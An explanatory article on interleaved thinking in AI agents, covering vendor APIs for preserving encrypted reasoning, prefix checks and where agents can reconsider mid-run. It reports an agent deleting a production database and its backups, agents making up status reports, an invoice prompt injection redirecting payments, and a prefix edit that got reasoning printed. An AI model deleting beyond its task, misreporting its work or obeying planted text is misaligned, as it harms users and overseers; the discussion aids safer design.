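# Thinking between tool calls: how AI agents reason at each step, and what it costs

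## What is thinking between tool calls, and how did it come about?

Interleaved thinking lets a large language model that uses external tools reason in writing after each tool result, before its next action. Earlier reasoning models that used tools reasoned only once, before their first action. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, offered the technique to developers under this name in May 2025. By late 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all sold models that work this way.

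The technique matters mainly for AI agents, which are language models that work on a task by repeatedly calling tools and reading the results. An agent fixing a program may search the code, open files, edit them and run tests over dozens of steps, and a test result at step twelve can show that the plan from step one was wrong.

### The agent loop

A language model by itself only generates text. It takes in a sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words) and produces more tokens one at a time, each based on everything before it. To act, it needs a second program, which developers call a harness. The harness sends the model a request containing the user's message and the name, purpose and accepted inputs of each available tool. To use a tool, the model generates a structured instruction, the tool call, and stops. The harness then carries out the call, for example by running a search or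 editing a file, and sends the outcome, the tool result, back to the model in a new request.

Google's *Thought Signatures*, a documentation page for the Gemini models, gives an example in which a user asks the model to check the status of flight AA100 and, if it is delayed, book a taxi for two hours before departure. The model responds with a call to a flight-status tool. The harness looks up the flight and sends a second request, which repeats the first and adds the model's call and the result (delayed, departure at 12 PM). The model then calls the booking tool for 10 AM. A third request repeats all of this and adds the booking confirmation. The model responds with text and no tool call, so the loop ends.

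Google calls each pass through this loop a step and the whole exchange, from the user's message to the model's final reply, a turn. Tool results are sent in the user's part of the message format, but they do not start a new turn. *Thinking*, Anthropic's main documentation page on the subject, likewise defines a loop of tool calls as one assistant turn, however many requests it takes. A run is the whole sequence of thoughts, calls and results for one task, and it can span several turns if the user steps in along the way. Because every request includes the history so far, a long run gradually fills the model's context window, the maximum number of tokens it can take in at once.

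Reasoning models add one more kind of output. Before answering, they generate working text in which they break the problem down and try approaches, and vendors' documents call this "thinking". OpenAI calls the units of this text reasoning tokens and, in *Reasoning models*, puts their number at a few hundred to tens of thousands, depending on the problem. It bills them as output, and they take up space in the context window. The Claude API returns each stretch of reasoning as a thinking block, and OpenAI's API returns it as a reasoning item. Developers normally get an encrypted copy of the reasoning that only the vendor's servers can read, with or without a readable summary.

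### One task, two ways

The effect of interleaving is easiest to see in a task with two tool calls. Anthropic's *Thinking in tool and multi-turn workflows* gives two versions of such a task. A user asks what the total revenue is from 150 units sold at $50 each, and how it compares with average monthly revenue. The model has a calculator and a database.

| Request | Thinking only at the start | Thinking after each result |
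|---|---|---|
| The user's question | Thought: multiply, then check the database. Call: calculator | Thought: multiply first. Call: calculator |
| Adds the result 7,500 | Call: database query | Thought: the total is in, now compare it with the average. Call: database query |
| Adds the result 5,200 | Reply: $7,500, which is 44% above average | Thought: $7,500 against $5,200 is a 44% increase. Reply: $7,500, which is 44% above average |

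Both versions make the same calls and end in the same reply, so the example shows where the reasoning goes but isn't evidence that the answers improve. The last row does differ in how the model reaches the 44% figure (7,500 / 5,200 ≈ 1.44). In the left-hand version it has to produce the figure in the same sentence that reports it, while in the right-hand version it works the figure out beforehand and has a chance to notice a mistake.

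A model without interleaved thinking still reads every tool result before its next call, because the result is part of the input on which every token of that call depends. A model that thought only once could therefore still book a taxi for 10 AM after the flight-status tool returned a noon departure. Anthropic notes that interleaving changes where thinking blocks appear, and that tool calls can chain with or without it. Without interleaving, the model has no room to work through a result in words before acting on it. The first token it generates after the result already belongs to the next call or to the reply, so any weighing of the result has to happen inside the computation that produces those tokens. With interleaved thinking, the model can first write down what the result means, compare it with what it expected and consider another course. Each token affects the ones after it, so the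 written conclusion influences the choice of the next action.

Thinking between tool calls is more useful the further a result departs from the plan. A calculator that returns 7,500 gives the model little to think about. Albert (2025) gives a fuller example in *Extended thinking with tool use*, an Anthropic notebook that now runs on Claude Sonnet 5.5. The user is hosting an outdoor dinner in Paris that evening and wants to know whether to move it indoors. Before the call, in the visible part of its thinking, the model notes only that it needs to check the weather. The tool, a mock-up, returns a temperature of 65 and the word "Rainy". In a new thinking block, the model notes that the data is sparse, with no forecast or timing, and decides to be open about those limits while still giving practical advice. Its reply recommends moving indoors and lists what it could not check. The model could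 not have thought about this particular result before the call, because it learned how sparse the data was only when the tool returned it. This is a single printed run on invented data, and Albert chose the second-highest effort level (effort is the setting that makes a model more or less willing to think and work at length) so that the examples would reliably produce thinking. He adds that the model usually answers a bare question about the weather in Paris by calling the tool without thinking first.

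A model can also write ordinary visible text between its calls, which blurs the boundary of the technique a little. In the Paris run, Claude's first response contained a thinking block, then a visible note on what it was about to check, then the call. Anthropic lists the models that always put their reasoning between calls in thinking blocks. As of November 2026 that list omits Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 5.5, which suggests that these models can write some of this reasoning as plain text. Several of the newest Claude models also write short progress updates between calls for the person watching the agent. These updates also arrive in thinking blocks, but Anthropic does not count them as interleaved thinking, and they can appear at steps where the model did no reasoning.

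### From ReAct to the defaults of 2026

Alternating thought and action is older than reasoning models. In October 2022 Shunyu Yao and colleagues published *ReAct*, a method that got models to alternate the two mainly by prompting. The prompt contained a few worked examples in which written thoughts alternated with actions and their results, and the model continued the pattern. The thoughts were ordinary, visible output text.

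Reasoning models, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2024, were trained to reason at length in a separate channel. At first, they did all of this reasoning before answering. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, followed the same order when using tools. Anthropic told developers in the model's documentation that Claude would show its reasoning before requesting tools, but that its response to a tool result would contain no thinking blocks. None would appear until the next user message that was not itself a tool result. Anthropic presented this as a design choice. A month later, it proposed a partial workaround, a "think" tool that only records a thought.

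OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini followed in April 2025 and combined reasoning with tool use more closely by calling tools while they reasoned. OpenAI's *Managing Function Calls With Reasoning Models*, a guide from the same month, warns developers that the model may need several tool calls before it finishes reasoning, which implies that reasoning can continue after the first call.

Anthropic introduced its own version, interleaved thinking, with Claude 4 in May 2025. Developers had to turn it on with a beta header, a line added to a request to opt in to an experimental feature. AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026) lists interleaved thinking as "Not supported" on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and "Supported with a beta header" on Claude 4. The header, whose name includes the date 14 May 2025, was still in use in autumn 2026. According to Anthropic's *Extended thinking*, Claude Opus 4.5,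 Sonnet 4.5 and the earlier Claude 4 models need it. Claude Haiku 4.5 does not support interleaved thinking, but the Claude API accepts the header on that model and ignores it, so a developer who adds it gets no error and no thinking between calls.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also began reasoning between tool calls. OpenAI released the gpt-oss models in August 2025. They can call tools as part of their chain of thought, and OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* describes that reasoning as crucial to their tool calling. Four more models that reason between tool calls came out later that year: MiniMax's M2 in October, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking in November, and DeepSeek V3.2 and Z.AI's GLM-4.7 in December.

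For Claude, the opt-in began to disappear in early 2026 with the 4.6 models and adaptive thinking, a mode in which the model decides at each request whether to think and for how long. As of November 2026, Anthropic describes interleaving as automatic on every model that supports this mode. On Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 and on Sonnet 4.6, however, thinking is off until the developer turns adaptive thinking on, while the Claude 5 models and their successors think by default. Even when thinking is on, "automatic" means only that the model may think after a result. Anthropic notes that at lower effort settings, Claude may skip thinking entirely on easy inputs. An agent on the newest Claude model can therefore make a series of calls with no reasoning in between, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did, but the model now decides at each step whether to think.

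OpenAI has no separate switch for interleaving. Its November 2026 guide names GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 as examples of reasoning models that can think between tool calls and can also produce visible text before and between stretches of thinking. Google does not use the term in the same way, but the behaviour is similar. In Google's *Gemini thinking*, thought steps for the Gemini 2.5 and 3 series appear in chronological order alongside the function calls (Google's name for tool calls), and in the taxi example each of the two calls carries its own encrypted record of the reasoning behind it.

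### New thinking and retained reasoning

Agent runs can differ in whether the model may do new thinking after a tool result, and in whether its earlier thinking stays in its input on later requests, which is called retained reasoning here. Existing terms tend not to distinguish the two.

Either can occur without the other. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced no new thinking after a tool result, but the harness had to send the original thinking block back with each result, so the opening plan stayed in view until the turn ended. The reverse happens when a harness lets a current model think at every step and leaves the old thinking blocks out of the history it sends back. Albert warns that the API accepts this and that Claude then continues without the reasoning it did before the tool call. (The rules for returning the blocks differ by vendor and model, and the next section covers them.)

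Retained reasoning may last only until the current turn ends, or it may carry over into later turns. During 2025 and 2026, vendors' defaults moved towards carrying it over. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* explains that o3 and o4-mini lost their reasoning tokens after each turn, while the visible input and output carried forward. That remained the default for OpenAI's models until GPT-5.6, which keeps earlier turns' reasoning unless the developer chooses otherwise. Google made the same change with Gemini 3.5 Flash. The table gives the defaults as of November 2026 for Claude and GPT models and as of June 2026 for Gemini, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as it was in 2025.

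| Model | New thinking after a tool result | Earlier turns' reasoning in view by default |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | No | No |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | No | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and earlier Claude 4 models | With the beta header | No |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | With the beta header | Yes |
| Claude models with adaptive thinking | Automatic | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | Yes | No |
| GPT-5.6 family | Yes | Yes |
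| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Yes | Yes |

The right-hand column starts to matter for an autonomous agent only when the user sends a second message. If someone gives an agent a task and leaves it to work for three hours, all its reasoning in that time belongs to one turn. An older model, which by default keeps only the current turn's reasoning, will still have its first thought in context at the hundredth tool call. When the second message arrives, that model loses all its earlier reasoning at once and keeps only the visible record of what it did.

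The term "interleaved thinking" can mislead because it sometimes covers more than thinking between tool calls. Fireworks AI, a company that hosts open-weight models, reproduces a diagram by Z.AI in which the term means reasoning that is also kept across the steps of one turn and starts afresh in the next. In its settings for Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 and 3.8 models, Fireworks AI offers "interleaved" and "preserved" as alternatives. The model can think between tool calls under both settings, which differ in whether the reasoning of earlier turns stays in view.

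Experiments on agents have the same ambiguity. Switching on interleaved thinking changes two things at once, because the agent thinks at each step and its earlier thoughts stay in the input for the rest of the turn. If the agent does better, that comparison alone cannot show which change made the difference. To test whether fresh reasoning helps at the moment of choice, a researcher can forbid thinking after tool results but leave the opening plan in view. To test whether it helps the agent to have its past reasons at hand, the researcher can let it think at every step but delete the earlier thoughts.

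## How does an agent's reasoning survive from one tool call to the next?

The model keeps nothing from one request to the next, so after each tool call the harness has to resend everything, including the model's own reasoning. If the new request omits the reasoning behind the call, the model has to continue without a record of why it made the call.

The harness can copy the visible parts, but not the reasoning of a current closed model, because the vendor never sends the full text in readable form. Vendors either give the harness an encrypted copy to store and send back, or keep the reasoning on their own servers and let the harness refer to it by an identifier. Anthropic and Google provide encrypted copies, and OpenAI offers both options.

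### Claude's thinking blocks

The two main fields of a Claude thinking block are `thinking`, which holds a summary of the reasoning or an empty string, and `signature`, which holds an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. When the harness sends the block back, the server decrypts the signature and puts the original reasoning, not the summary, into the model's prompt. The server also uses the signature to verify that Claude generated the block. Anthropic says the server ignores any text a developer writes into a `thinking` field that came back empty.

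In Anthropic's one-tool example, a user asks about the weather in Paris, and the model responds with a thinking block and a call to `get_weather`. The harness runs the tool, gets back 88°F, and sends a second request containing the original question, the model's entire response unchanged, and the tool result. The model replies with the temperature, though it could have started that reply with a new thinking block. A harness that takes the response apart and rebuilds it, perhaps because its database has no place for an empty thinking block, risks losing or altering the reasoning.

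As of November 2026, Anthropic requires the harness to return every thinking block within a turn that uses tools, complete and in the original order. For earlier turns, it recommends returning all thinking blocks and letting the API filter out any the model should not have. A developer who is not using tools may omit thinking from earlier turns, but may not remove a block from between two that are kept.

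Sometimes the API returns a `redacted_thinking` block, which contains reasoning that Anthropic has withheld for safety. It has an encrypted `data` field and no readable text. The harness has to return this block too, and a program that keeps only `thinking` blocks will lose it.

### Prefix checks

At first, the encryption protected the block but did not tie it to a conversation. *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, a cryptography blog post from May 2026, describes tests in which the OpenAI and Anthropic APIs always rejected altered blocks but accepted unaltered old ones in other sessions and even from other accounts. Both companies have since added checks on the prefix, the text that comes before a block.

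Anthropic's version, which it calls preserved thinking, began with Claude Fable 5.1 and applied by default to API accounts created from 31 August 2026. According to Anthropic's *preserved thinking*, the server checks that the system prompt, the tools and every earlier message have not changed since the model generated a thinking block. Each block also records the one before it. A developer can therefore delete the oldest thinking blocks, but deleting one from the middle invalidates all the later ones.

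The check is meant to prevent distillation (training a rival model on Claude's reasoning without permission). According to Anthropic's help-centre article *Preserved thinking*, which shares its title with the documentation page, a user who edited the part of the conversation before a thinking block could get Claude to decrypt and print its reasoning. The check also affects ordinary harnesses, because many of them routinely edit the conversation history.

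In a typical edit, the harness adds a reminder after each batch of tool results, such as a request to read several files at once, and deletes it on the next request so that reminders don't pile up. The deletion changes the prefix, so the thinking after that point fails the check. The same happens when a harness writes the current time into the system prompt on each request, adds an ordinary tool partway through, or replaces the oldest messages with a summary while keeping the recent ones word for word. An image link can also cause a failure if the address now returns a different picture. Adding messages at the end or changing the output limit is safe.

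By default, the API rejects the whole request if a check fails. A developer can instead have the API drop the affected block and every thinking block after it, so that the request succeeds. The response lists the removed blocks if the developer has turned on the beta feature for this. Anthropic recommends dropping blocks only as a stopgap, because it can significantly increase the number of output tokens.

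Anthropic lets the harness add system messages partway through a conversation to give reminders or change instructions. A reminder can be set to expire, after which the model no longer receives it, though the harness leaves it in the history. When a conversation grows too long, Anthropic recommends summarising everything into one message and starting again without the old thinking blocks. It says this performs about as well as more elaborate schemes for most workloads, but gives no figures. It advises against doing this between a tool call and its result, when the model still needs its reasoning to finish the step.

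As of December 2026, Anthropic applies the check to Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 for accounts created on or after 31 August, and to Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 for all accounts. Its own products, such as Claude Code, handle the blocks for the user.

### OpenAI's reasoning items

OpenAI's Responses API can store the history on the server. The harness sends the new tool result with a `previous_response_id`, the identifier of the model's last response, and the server adds the earlier messages, calls and reasoning items. As of October 2026, OpenAI keeps stored responses for 30 days by default. A developer can keep them without that limit by attaching them to a "conversation" object. The harness doesn't have to resend the history, but OpenAI still bills for all the earlier input tokens in the chain.

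Some organisations don't allow OpenAI to store their data. For them, each reasoning item includes an `encrypted_content` field, and the harness keeps all output items and sends them back in their original order. OpenAI says that for customers with a zero-data-retention agreement, the server decrypts the reasoning in memory, uses it for the next response and discards it without writing it to disk.

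Developers need to choose between the two methods early in a run. In July 2025, a developer reported in the forum post *Unable to fetch encrypted content with stored responses* that the API would not return an encrypted copy of reasoning it had already stored. As a result, the developer could not move a conversation to another project or resume it after the 30 days had passed.

For GPT-5.3-Codex and later models, OpenAI also asks developers to resend a label on the model's visible messages. *Create a model response* defines this label, the `phase` field, which marks a message as intermediate commentary or as the final answer. Without it, the model may mistake an update such as "I'll inspect the logs" for its final answer and stop early.

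OpenAI introduced its own prefix check with GPT-6.2. As of November 2026, OpenAI removes a reasoning item if the harness has inserted or edited content before it, for example by rewriting an old tool result. Deleting whole items does not by itself trigger OpenAI's check, whereas deleting an earlier message invalidates Claude's later blocks. When a check fails, OpenAI drops the reasoning and continues, while Anthropic rejects the request unless the developer chooses otherwise.

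### Gemini and open-weight models

Google attaches the model's encrypted reasoning, called a thought signature, to the function call or text that the reasoning produced. As of August 2026, Google requires these signatures on Gemini 3 models for every step of the current turn, which begins at the last user message that is not a tool result. The API checks that the first function call in each step still has its signature, and the request fails if one is missing, even at the lowest thinking level of Gemini 3 Flash. When the model makes several calls at once, only the first has a signature. Signatures on ordinary text replies are optional, though Google warns that leaving them out may degrade performance.

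Google also documents a way around the check for when a harness has to supply calls that Gemini never made, for example because another model began the run. The developer can enter a fixed dummy string in place of the signature. Google calls this a last resort because it makes the model perform worse.

Open-weight models don't need encryption, because whoever runs the model can read its reasoning as plain text. The harness sends this text to the program that runs the model. A chat template, code that turns the list of messages into one sequence of tokens for the model, determines whether that sequence includes earlier reasoning. OpenAI's gpt-oss models use a format called harmony, which includes the raw reasoning. OpenAI warns developers not to show that reasoning to end users, since it can contain harmful content or reveal instructions.

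No signature protects the reasoning here, so a mistake in the template or the serving software can remove it without an error. An earlier version of vLLM, a widely used program for running open-weight models, apparently dropped gpt-oss's reasoning messages twice, according to a machine-written answer on its forum, *can we preserve reasoning state across turns for multi-turn conversations for gpt-oss*. The answer says vLLM now preserves the reasoning as long as the harness returns it in a separate field.

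### Which reasoning the model keeps

On models that by default keep only the current turn's reasoning, the API removes thinking blocks from earlier turns before they reach the model, even if the harness sends them back. The table lists the defaults for Claude and GPT models as of November 2026 and how a developer can change them.

| Models | Reasoning kept by default | How a developer can change it |
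|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 and later Opus models, Sonnet 4.6 and later Sonnet models, Haiku 5.5, all Fable and Mythos models | All turns | Context editing, a setting that clears old thinking |
| Earlier Claude Opus and Sonnet models, Haiku models up to 4.5 | Turn in progress | The same setting, used to keep more |
| GPT-5.6 family | All turns | Set `reasoning.context` to `current_turn` |
| GPT-5.5 and earlier | Turn in progress | None documented |
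| GPT-6.1 Sol | Default not given; supports all turns | Set `reasoning.context` |

For OpenAI's models, each response has a field that shows which mode the API used. The modes make no difference on the first request, since there is no earlier reasoning to keep.

Anthropic says that keeping the reasoning does not hurt performance. The drawback is that it takes up space in the context window, which a later section covers.

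OpenAI's 2025 cookbook for o3 and o4-mini, a guide with worked code, is now only partly correct. It still matches the current guide on the main point, that the harness should return reasoning items within a tool loop, and it reports that doing so improves results on SWE-bench, a coding benchmark, by about 3%. It also says that the API discards reasoning from earlier turns and that the models are trained to do without it, but this no longer describes the default on GPT-5.6. OpenAI's guide changed some time after early June 2026, when OpenAI still described reasoning tokens as discarded between turns.

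The cookbook's advice on old reasoning items has also become risky. It describes sending them back as "harmless" because the API used to remove any that no longer applied. On GPT-5.6, the API puts them into the prompt instead, so a harness that always sends everything will use more of the context window after an upgrade from GPT-5.5, even if its code doesn't change. The cookbook's instruction to request `encrypted_content` explicitly does no harm but is no longer necessary, because the API now includes the field by default when it isn't storing responses.

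### Switching models in the middle of a run

A harness may switch models partway through a run to save money, or switch to a fallback model after a safety classifier blocks a request. The new model can usually read the visible history but may not be able to read the old model's reasoning. The table shows which other models can read the reasoning of Claude's newest models on Anthropic's own API, as of November 2026.

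| Model that produced the reasoning | Other models that can read it |
|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 |
| Opus 5.5 | Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1, Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 |
| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Each other, Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 |
| Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Each other |

When an agent switches models partway through a run, its earlier reasoning usually carries over if the new model is more capable, but not if it is less capable. For example, reasoning carries over from Opus 5.5 to Fable 5.1 but not from Fable 5.1 to Opus 5.5. Anthropic lists limits on moving reasoning to less capable models with weaker safeguards as one of its measures against distillation. The API drops reasoning blocks the new model can't read, without returning an error or charging for them. Anthropic advises developers to keep sending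 these blocks so that they are available if the run switches back to a model that can read them.

OpenAI has similar limits. Reasoning carries over only within a model family, and switching to a less capable model in the same family also removes it. OpenAI's guidance is not entirely consistent, since the same guide says the Sol, Terra and Luna versions of GPT-5.6 can reuse each other's reasoning and mentions no exception for switching to a less capable version. Switching to an OpenAI model that does not reason can fail. A developer in the forum thread *Switching model with Responses API breaks multi-shot context* got an error message with instructions to remove the reasoning items and try again.

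Changing accounts can have the same effect as changing models. Thinking blocks from Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 work only in the account that produced them or in a linked one. One reason Anthropic gives is that reasoning can contain private information, which a leaked transcript should not expose. Signatures from its other models are meant to work across cloud platforms, but for several hours on 23 January 2026 they did not, and Anthropic's *Elevated errors* (2026) advised customers not to mix traffic between Amazon's, Google's and Anthropic's own services.

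### What the developer can see

In mid-2025, Anthropic still returned the full reasoning of Claude Sonnet 3.7 but only summaries for the Claude 4 models. As of November 2026, no setting returns Claude's raw reasoning. A `display` setting gives developers three options:

- **Summarized** returns a readable summary, which a different model writes. It is the default on Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models.
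- **Omitted** returns blocks with no text. It is the default on most newer models, including the whole Claude 5 generation. Visible text arrives sooner, but the developer still pays for all the reasoning.
- **Updates**, a beta feature, hides the reasoning and shows only short progress updates.

OpenAI returns a summary of a model's reasoning only if the developer asks for one, and for its latest models it may first require the organisation to verify its identity.

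A developer who reads a summary is therefore reading a second model's account of the reasoning, while the agent continues from the original. Asking the agent to write out its reasoning in its reply is not a reliable way around this, because the API may refuse such a request on several of the newest Claude models.

A progress update covers what the model has just found and what it will do next. Before editing a file, for example, the model might report that it has found why a login token expires and is about to fix it. The update comes directly before the tool call, in a block separate from any reasoning. The developer sees a summary of a sentence or two, but the model gets the full update back on the next request. The model writes at most one update per call, and fewer at higher effort and in long chains of calls.

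Anthropic does not count these updates as interleaved thinking, which makes it harder to measure how often an agent thinks between calls. With the summarized setting, an update looks the same as a block of reasoning, so counting blocks can overstate how often the agent thinks. With the updates setting, any block with text is an update. An empty block is usually reasoning, but it can be an update whose text did not come through.

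### How failures show themselves

Some mistakes stop the run with an error, while others remove the reasoning and let the agent carry on.

| What happened | Vendor | What the developer sees |
|---|---|---|
| The harness edited, reordered or filtered thinking blocks in the latest response | Anthropic | Error: the blocks "cannot be modified" |
| The harness changed earlier history on a model with a prefix check | Anthropic | Error: the block is "bound to a different conversation" |
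| The harness changed earlier history on GPT-6.2 or later | OpenAI | No error; the response can give `prefix_mismatch` as the reason for the removal |
| The harness lost the signature on a function call | Google | Error naming the call that lacks its signature |
| The harness placed a tool result between two parallel calls | Google | Error |
| The harness cited a reasoning item that OpenAI had not stored | OpenAI | Error: item "not found" |
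| The developer turned thinking on or off during a turn | Anthropic | No error; the response has no thinking blocks |

The fault can lie in software the developer did not write. In the forum post *Gemini 3 Flash Preview*, a user of Google's agent development kit suspected that its database component was stripping the signatures before saving a session. The agent crashed when it reloaded the history. Error messages usually indicate the cause. For example, Anthropic's error gives the position of an altered thinking block in the request.

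A quick fix for an error can make an agent lose its reasoning without anyone noticing. The developer in *Requests API does not support manual context management?* got past the "not found" error by turning the reasoning item into an ordinary message. The request then worked, but the item contained only a summary, so the model continued without its full reasoning. Albert warned that leaving out all of Claude's thinking blocks may not cause an error either. In both cases the agent still calls tools and gives plausible answers.

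Developers have to check for these losses. Anthropic's and OpenAI's APIs can both list dropped reasoning in a field called `input_transformations`, though Anthropic's requires a beta header to show it. A missing thinking block in a response may mean that the API disabled thinking, or only that the model skipped thinking at that step. Token counts can also help, since Anthropic warns that the first response after a switch to an unlinked account may be slower and use more tokens.

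## At which points in a run can an agent now stop and reconsider?

Thinking done before the first tool call can draw only on the user's request, the agent's instructions and the descriptions of its tools. The facts that make an action dangerous often arrive later, in a tool result. For example, a folder turns out to hold another team's files, an error suggests that the agent is working on the wrong system, or a web page contains instructions the user never gave. A model that can think after each result can reason about such a fact in words before acting on it.

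The number of these opportunities in a run depends on when the model thinks and how it groups its calls. If it thinks only up front, a turn of 40 tool calls has one. With interleaved thinking and one call per response, the turn has 41, one before the first call and one after each result. With four calls per response instead, it has 11. If the model puts all 40 calls into a single script, the turn has two, one before the script starts and one after it ends.

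### An example: clearing old storage folders

Suppose a user asks an agent to clear out old storage folders. Deleting a folder that nobody uses is worth 10 to the user, deleting one that another team still uses costs 1,000, and leaving a folder alone is worth 0. If p is the chance that another team uses the folder, deleting it is worth on average

(1 − p) × 10 − p × 1,000 = 10 − 1,010p

This is positive when p is below about 1% (10 / 1,010). The agent initially estimates p at 0.5%. At step 8, it lists the folder's contents and finds recent files from another team, which raises its estimate to 30%.

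| Point in the run | Chance that another team uses the folder | Average value of deleting it |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5% | 0.995 × 10 − 0.005 × 1,000 = +4.95 |
| After the listing at step 8 | 30% | 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 1,000 = −293 |

The plan to delete was reasonable given what the agent knew at the start, but after one listing, the same action had a large expected loss. The listing doesn't have to prove that the folder is in use. Suppose another team uses 500 of 100,000 folders. Recent files from that team appear in 85% of the folders it uses, which is 425, and in 1% of the 99,500 unused ones, which is 995, where an automatic process might have left them. If the agent finds such files, the probability that the folder is in use is 425 out of 1,420, or 30%.

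The model reads the listing whether or not it thinks afterwards, so thinking helps only if it changes the next call. If the agent would have skipped the folder anyway, thinking only adds tokens. If, for example, the agent skips 90% of such folders without thinking and 95% with it, thinking saves on average 0.05 × 293, or about 15, for each folder with an alarming listing.

Thinking can also change calls for the worse. On the assumptions above, only about 14 folders in 1,000 have an alarming listing, and deleting any of the other 986 is worth about 9.2. If thinking makes the agent 5 percentage points more likely to skip any folder, it gains about 208 per 1,000 folders by skipping alarming ones and loses about 455 by skipping harmless ones. Thinking helps only if it makes the agent better at telling alarming listings from harmless ones. A later section covers the evidence on whether it does.

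The agent can also ask the other team whether anyone uses the folder, and delete it only if nobody does. If asking lowers the payoff by 1 and always gets a correct answer, this option is worth 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6 on average, which is more than skipping the folder or deleting it straight away.

### What a plan made at the start can still do

A plan made before the first call can include a rule for handling the listing, even though the agent hasn't seen it yet. For example, the agent could decide at step 1 to list every folder before deleting it and to skip any with recent files from another team. With the figures above, this rule raises the average value per folder from 4.95 to 9.10 without any thinking after the listing. The agent deletes 99% of the unused folders and, by mistake, the 15% of used ones whose listing looks harmless (0.995 × 0.99 × 10 − 0.005 × 0.15 × 1,000 ≈ 9.10). The rule is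 still in the agent's context at step 8, even on Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The rule covers only what the model foresaw. Suppose a listing shows only files that are three years old, and one is a note that the company must keep the folder for a court case. Under the rule, the agent would delete the folder. A model without interleaved thinking may still react to the note, but it can't first reason that the note matters more than the rule.

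An older model that thinks only at the start of a turn can think again if the developer splits the task into two turns. In the first turn, the agent lists the folders and reports what it found. The harness then sends a user message asking it to delete the ones that are safe to delete. This starts a new turn, so the model can reason about the listings. The developer has to choose the break in advance, whereas with interleaved thinking the model can stop to think after any result that turns out to matter.

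### Where new thinking can change the next action

An agent that reads web pages, emails or documents may encounter a prompt injection, an instruction that someone has planted to make the agent act against its user's wishes. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the month's invoices, and one invoice includes a notice that the supplier has changed banks, with a new account number. At the start, the agent knows only that it has invoices to pay. After reading this one, it can note that the new account number came from the document and not from the user, compare it with earlier payments, and ask the user about the difference. But the planted text is still in the model's input while it reasons, so a persuasive injection may influence the reasoning too.

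An agent's opening plan may also no longer fit after an unexpected error. In April 2026, an agent in the code editor Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car-rental businesses. According to the AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), the agent was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it hit a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. The volume held the live database and its backups, and the deletion caused a 30-hour crisis for the company and its customers.

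When the agent planned a routine staging task, it had no reason to consider deleting a volume. It considered this only after the error, when it could have asked whether the volume belonged to staging alone. It would have needed to look up the answer, but thinking could have led it to do so before deleting anything. A pause at that point would have been useful, though we can't know whether it would have prevented the deletion.

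Some errors are misleading because the action worked. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, point out that a request can time out after the system has carried out the change. An agent that sends a payment, receives a time-out and sends it again may pay twice. If it thinks after the error, it can consider that the first payment may have gone through and check the account before retrying.

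An agent can reconsider just before it writes, deletes, pays or sends something, when there is nothing to undo yet. The model thinks in the same response as the call, directly before it, so it can compare the exact action with everything it has read so far. For commands such as restarts, deletions and configuration changes, Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* recommends checking that the evidence supports that specific action, since a signal that looks like a known failure can have a different cause. For example, an agent may be about to restart a slow server because it suspects a memory leak, when the real cause is a backup that the restart would interrupt.

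This check matters most when the agent can't undo the action. *POLAR* (2026), a paper on preventing risky tool calls, cites a definition from STRIPS, an early approach to automated planning, in which an action is reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the initial state. By that definition, whether a deletion is reversible depends on the state of the system as well as on the command. Deleting a database is reversible if a good backup exists somewhere else. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that, according to PocketOS founder Jer Crane, Railway kept its backups on the same volume as the live data, so one call deleted both. An agent that assumes it can restore from a backup may need another tool call to check.

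Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* lists actions that an agent should confirm with the user first. These include destructive actions, such as deleting files or dropping database tables. They also include actions that are hard to reverse, such as overwriting the shared history of a code project, and actions that other people will see, such as posting comments or sending messages. Anthropic wrote this guidance for Opus 4.6, the model in the PocketOS incident, because without it the model might take such actions unprompted.

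An agent can also stop and check before it declares the task done. Suppose a coding agent runs 30 tests at step 35, sees two fail, changes the code and never runs the tests again. It would then have no basis for reporting that all tests pass, and it could not have foreseen this problem when it made its opening plan. Before replying, the agent can look for a tool result that supports each claim it is about to make. Anthropic says that in its tests, an instruction to do this nearly eliminated made-up status reports from Claude Fable 5, even on tasks meant to elicit them. It gives no figures, and it tested the instruction rather than comparing runs with and without thinking.

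The last reply also ends the turn, so an agent working unattended can't correct it until someone writes back. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* describes the opposite mistake, in which the model announces its next step and ends the turn without taking it. Rereading the last paragraph before replying can catch this too.

### Where no thinking can come in between

Even a model with interleaved thinking can think only while it is generating a response, so it cannot reconsider between two actions in the same response.

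**Several calls in one response.** According to Anthropic's *Parallel tool use*, Claude 4 and later models make several calls at once by default when a request benefits from it. In the storage task, the model could list a folder and delete it in the same response. It would then have written the deletion before seeing the listing, regardless of the order in which the calls run.

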